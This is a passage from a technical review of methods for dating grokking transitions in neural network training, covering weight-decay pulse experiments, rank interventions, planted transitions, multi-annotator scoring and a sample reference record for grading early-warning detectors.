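A rule fixed in advance can still fail. Wang and colleagues set their alarm threshold by a rule of thumb, without tuning it to either set of seeds, and the alarm never went off on one set. Overfitting therefore can't be the cause. The result suggests that the rule is too sensitive to differences between runs.

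### Changing the training and watching the date move

Interventions can produce a reference date without using any detector's signal. Lin and Wang did this with short changes in weight decay, which they call pulses. On their parity task, the experiment works as follows:

1. Train a network normally, with a weight decay of 5.0, and save its complete state every 25 epochs. This includes the optimiser's memory and the random-number generator as well as the weights.
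2. Start ten copies from one saved state. Raise weight decay in five of them by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25, and lower it by the same amounts in the other five.
3. Return weight decay to 5.0 after 500 epochs and continue training each copy.
4. Record when each copy reaches a chosen test accuracy and subtract the date for the original run.
5. Repeat from the next saved state.

For one example run, the test used 331 starting points and 3,310 copies. Weight-decay pulses early in the plateau changed when the network generalised, but not in a consistent order, so a larger increase might have less effect than a smaller one. With later pulses, larger increases made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later. This consistent order appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% accuracy, while its test accuracy was still at chance.

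Lin and Wang dated the change in three runs by the first starting point at which the effects followed the order of the doses. The order had to hold for both increases and decreases, and at four accuracy thresholds from 60% to 95%. Effects could still meet this strict rule by chance. Five effects in random order would line up from smallest to largest or the reverse 1 time in 60. The four thresholds use the same copies, so they would often agree. If they always agreed, and increases and decreases were independent, the chance at one starting point would be 1 in 3,600. With about 185 starting points between epochs 375 and 5,000, the chance of a date that is much too early is roughly 5%. Requiring several ordered starting points in a row would reduce this risk.

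The resulting date does not depend on key frequencies, effective rank or the local learning coefficient, so it could independently check a detector that uses one of these. Lin and Wang also checked the size of the weights, since weight decay acts on it directly. It stayed within about 4% of its starting level during the plateau, and its changes were almost unrelated to the growing order in the effects.

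The date still depends on behaviour, because Lin and Wang measure each pulse's effect by when test accuracy crosses a threshold. It also exists only for runs that generalise, because there is no crossing for a pulse to shift in a negative control that never reaches the threshold.

A more basic limit is that the experiment dates only one change, the point at which weight decay begins to control the pace of generalisation. This change could happen before or after the network forms a usable circuit. In the example run, the change happened around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, while accuracy crossed 95% at about epoch 9,600. An alarm at epoch 7,000 would be 1,500 to 2,000 epochs late for the change in weight decay's role, but about 2,600 epochs early for the rise in accuracy.

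The same pulses give a second candidate date. Lin and Wang took the weights of a pulsed copy and of the original run when each first reached 95% accuracy, then gradually blended one set into the other. If the test loss rises sharply along the way, the two networks have reached separate solutions. For later pulses this rise almost disappeared, which suggests that a pulse could no longer push the network towards a separate solution. On the parity task, this happened at about the time the effects became ordered, but on modular addition the rise was already small well before then.

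### Can the signal move without the transition?

Interventions can also separate a detector's signal from the event it is meant to detect. Mehendale and Chopra added a penalty that pushed simple networks towards low rank from the start. By step 11,500, effective rank had fallen to about 79, compared with 116 in networks without the penalty. But the penalty delayed the 95% crossing from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A detector that fired whenever rank was low would have falsely signalled that generalisation was close.

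They also limited the rank of matrices directly, by writing each one as the product of two smaller matrices. The two-matrix form sped up grokking, but the limit on rank slowed it down. The ordinary simple network reached 95% accuracy at about step 12,483, compared with step 1,667 for a network with the two-matrix form and no limit on rank, and step 2,450 for one limited to rank 64. Without the comparison to the two-matrix network with no limit, low rank would have seemed to speed up grokking.

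In the transformers, limiting the neurons' input matrix to 32 directions left the crossing almost unchanged, while limiting the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. These results are good evidence that low rank does not cause grokking. A detector can still work by measuring a side effect, but it may fail when the training method changes.

Xu's interventions give the opposite result on some tasks. Xu's detector measures how much the result of two updates depends on their order. Increasing this dependence made networks grok about 32% sooner on command translation and 50% sooner on parentheses, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This result is harder to interpret, because blocking part of every update could slow many kinds of learning.

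### Transitions planted at a known step

Researchers could also plant a transition by adding a new kind of example to the training data at, say, step 20,000. Any alarm for the new skill before that step must be false. But the network only starts seeing the examples at step 20,000, and it might learn the skill at step 20,100, at step 35,000 or never. Calculating a detector's lead time would still require dating the learning itself from behavioural or mechanistic evidence.

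The detector might also respond to the change in the data. Two extra copies of the run would help check this, one continuing on the old data and the other trained on the new examples with randomly shuffled answers. If the detector also fires in the copy with shuffled answers, it may be responding to unfamiliar data or to memorisation, so the alarm is poor evidence that the network has learned the new rule.

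### Several annotators instead of one date

Where reasonable people would choose different dates, a reference can record the disagreement. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, Van den Burg and Williams (2020) asked five annotators to mark the abrupt changes in each of 37 real-world time series. A detection counted as correct if it fell within five time points of a mark. Precision is the share of detections that match any annotator's mark. Recall is the share of each annotator's marks that the detector found, averaged over the annotators.

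The same method would work on a training curve. Suppose three analysts place the onset of one transition at steps 10,000, 10,500 and 12,500, and the margin is 500 steps. An alarm at step 10,250 matches two of them, so precision is 1 and recall is two-thirds. An alarm at step 12,500 also has a precision of 1, but its recall is only one-third. The score therefore rewards agreement with most analysts without treating the third as simply wrong. (The original method also counts the start of every series as a change, which this example leaves out.)

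The margin has to be chosen carefully. If checkpoints are 250 steps apart, a margin of five time points covers 1,250 steps, which is longer than many of the lead times in the grokking literature. With a margin of 2,500 steps, both alarms in the example would receive a perfect score.

Using several annotators reduces the influence of any one person's threshold, but they may all make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading curve. They should mark the curve without seeing the detector's output. If the alarm appears on their plot, they may place the onset near it, and the reference would then no longer be independent of the detector.

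### A reference record for one run

Researchers could publish these details with each reference date, so others know which detectors they can grade with it. The record below is for one of Mehendale and Chopra's later transformers, the seed 22 run, which was trained on addition modulo 97 for 25,000 steps. It has separate entries for a behavioural and a mechanistic date.

| Item | Behavioural date | Mechanistic date |
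|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Accuracy on the test pairs | Effective rank of the matrix leading into the neurons |
| Landmark | First checkpoint at 95% or more, a late point in the rise | Steepest fall after step 4,000 |
| Date | Step 13,000 | Step 14,000 |
| Interval | 12,750 to 13,000 | 13,750 to 14,500 |
| Inputs used | Answers to the test pairs at each checkpoint | Weights at each checkpoint, including later ones for smoothing |
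| Detectors barred | Any that use test accuracy, test loss or margins on the same pairs | Any that use effective rank or another measure of the same matrix's directions |
| Also barred from both | Any detector that someone tuned on this run | Any detector that someone tuned on this run |

The behavioural interval is the 250 steps between the last checkpoint below 95% and the first one above it. The mechanistic interval runs from one checkpoint before the recorded date to two after it, because smoothing can place a sudden fall 500 steps too early. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which landmark to use, so a researcher who prefers the midpoint of the accuracy curve would need a separate entry.

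Either the behavioural or the mechanistic date could check Wang and colleagues' detector, because it uses the network's answers to 100 training pairs. Only the behavioural date could check a detector based on effective rank. Either date could check a detector based on Fourier concentration in the embedding, but the behavioural date would be the more independent test, because the detector uses the same saved weights as the mechanistic date.

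A negative control also needs a recorded date. The run with seed 12 used the same settings but ended with only 8.2% test accuracy, so its behavioural date would be "after step 25,000, or never".

Suppose a permitted detector fires at step 12,000 in the run with seed 22. It leads the behavioural date by 750 to 1,000 steps and the mechanistic date by 1,750 to 2,500 steps. In these networks, accuracy reaches 50% about 1,060 steps before it reaches 95%, on average, which would put the 50% point for this run near step 11,940. The detector would therefore have fired when the network was already answering about half the test pairs correctly.
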